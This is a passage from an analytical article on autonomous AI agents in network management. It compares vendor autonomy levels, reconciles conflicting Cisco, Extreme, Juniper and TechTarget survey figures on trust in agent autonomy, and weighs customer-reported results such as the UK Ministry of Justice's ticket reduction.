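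| Suggestion only | Propose | Accurate and relevant proposals over time |
| Assisted execution | Act after explicit approval | No repeated unsafe or blocked actions |
| Conditional autonomy | Act within set policies | Consistent adherence to those policies |
| Expanded autonomy | Handle broader work independently | Auditable history and predictable behaviour |

Bonner's first two steps both put a person in the loop. At the third, people may be over or above it, depending on whether anyone watches. His steps are more specific than HPE's advice to increase automation "at your own pace", because they name the kind of evidence to look for. They still include no numbers, and "no repeated unsafe actions" could be read as allowing one. The condition that the agent adhere to policies is also weak if outside software enforces them, since even a bad agent would then comply. A team would learn more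 from how many proposals the software refused.

Bonner admits that he has regularly clicked through routine approvals himself. He blames this on approval systems being designed to treat trivial and critical requests alike.

### What the surveys asked

Customers' attitudes are harder to establish than product settings. Surveys seem to contradict each other, partly because they asked different people different questions. The table gives the questions as closely as possible from the sponsors' published summaries, which omit the full wording.

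| Published by | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with the research firm Omdia | 1,396 respondents | Comfortable with high or full autonomy on production networks | 80% |
| | | Endorse full autonomy with no human oversight | 24% |
| | | Expect to work in an "AI-led model" within twelve months | 84% |
| Extreme | 200 senior IT executives | Would trust agents with specific, narrow actions without oversight | 89% |
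| | | Would allow fully autonomous decisions | 10% |
| | | Keep a human in the loop now | 60% |
| | | Expect to take people out of decisions within about a year | 57% |
| Juniper, from the research firm ESG (by 2024) | Users of network AI or automation | Use it for alerts only | 33% |
| | | Use its recommendations, but carry them out themselves | 38% |
| | | Comfortable with fully automated use | 29% |
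| TechTarget | Network professionals | Want tools that decide and act | 46% |
| | | Want tools that guide but don't act | 41% |

One network manager can belong to all of these majorities without contradicting herself, because the survey questions are about "the network" and her answer depends on the action. She might approve every firewall change herself but let an agent restart access points, while never letting software decide everything. She could then truthfully tell Cisco that she is comfortable with high autonomy, and tell Extreme that she trusts agents with narrow actions, keeps a human in the loop and would not allow fully autonomous decisions. If she plans to stop approving VLAN repairs next spring, she may also expect people to leave the loop within a year.

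Cisco's 24% and Extreme's 10% both seem to be about full autonomy, so the gap between them needs another explanation. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because even with only 200 respondents, random sampling would normally put Extreme's figure within about four percentage points of the true value. The wording may explain more of it, since people can endorse an idea they wouldn't allow on their own network. The respondents also differ, and neither group was necessarily a random sample.

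Cisco's results are hard to reconcile even with each other. Cisco reports that its respondents were "unanimous" about their conditions for trusting an agent, including approval gates and ways to override it, yet it also reports that 24% of them want no human oversight. These results can both be true if people wanted approval gates for some actions and not others, or if "unanimous" only means that the conditions were popular in every group.

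The size of Cisco's sample is unclear too. Its report preview lists 1,396 respondents, while a Cisco product page refers to 1,000 IT leaders plus an analysis of network traffic. The 1,000 may be rounded or a subgroup, but Cisco explains neither number. According to the preview, a full report will include results by region and segment, which might settle the question.

Another Cisco figure changed meaning between the two documents. In the preview's chart, 51% of organisations that use AI have agents in production for network operations, but the product page omits the qualifier and gives the figure as 51% of organisations. If two-thirds of organisations used AI, the share of all organisations would be 34%. The figure also doesn't indicate what the agents are allowed to do, and an agent that only summarises alerts would presumably count.

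Extreme's 57% figure comes from press coverage of its survey, which referred to an expectation that humans would be removed from decisions. Nispel, in *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking*, describes the same expectation as *reducing* human involvement in routine decisions and moving from in the loop to on the loop, which is a much smaller step. Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026* also gives 57% as the share of organisations that expect measurable results from AI within weeks, so the two findings are easy to confuse.

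### What sponsorship does to the figures

A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to ask, how to phrase the questions and which answers to put in the headline. Cisco puts its results under the heading "The Autonomy Consensus Already Happened". It could have used the same data to report that three-quarters of respondents did not endorse autonomy without human oversight. Extreme published the low figure of 10%, but Nispel uses it to argue for "guided autonomy", which Extreme sells.

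The choice of respondents may matter most. Extreme surveyed top executives and vice presidents of IT. A study by the research firm EMA, hosted on the software company Broadcom's website, found that 47% of participants get false or mistaken insights from their network AI "somewhat to very often". Engineers and architects noticed such mistakes more often than managers and executives. A survey of executives is therefore likely to find more trust than a survey of the staff who would have to repair any damage.

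What people say they want from AI is also weak evidence of what they let it do. Broadcom reports that 98% of IT professionals want AI to take automated actions, which could include anything from restarting a port to rewriting firewall rules. TechTarget asked people to choose between tools that act and tools that only guide, and found an almost even split. The ESG survey on Juniper Networks' blog also offered separate categories, and only 29% chose full automation. The questions are too different to conclude from Cisco's later figure of 80% that comfort with autonomy has nearly tripled.

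The share of customers who have switched on each action would be better evidence. HPE runs Mist as a cloud service that stores those settings, so it could publish how many organisations let Marvis add missing VLANs and how many later turned that off.

### Results that customers report

The best-known result comes from the UK Ministry of Justice. In HPE's May 2026 announcement, Nava Ramanan, the ministry's director of technology, says the approach helped cut service desk tickets by about 75%. The ministry also took over management of around 15,000 devices from outside contractors. Fierce Network repeats the 75% figure and attributes it to HPE, but gives no measurement of its own.

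A named public official is a better source than an anonymous customer, but the figure is weak evidence about autonomous repairs. The ministry had been changing its network for four years, and HPE announced several of the new autonomous actions only on the day it published the quotation. Better equipment or a new support team could have removed many of the tickets. Nobody has published how many repairs the software made, how many were wrong or how the ministry's staff supervised them.

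Cisco's examples are weaker evidence. Cisco had more than 300 customers on Cloud Control when it became generally available. It reported that one of them, an unnamed software company, resolved a recurring fault in under 10 minutes after earlier investigations had taken more than 10 hours. People and agents worked on the fault together in a live session. Extreme says that Coworker helps teams solve problems "up to 15x faster" but doesn't explain how it measured this. It quotes a customer, an engineer at Vandalia Health, who says his team is excited to get started but reports no results.

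Nobody appears to have published an independent check of any of these results. They measure only speed or the number of tickets, not how often an agent made a harmful change or how long the harm lasted.
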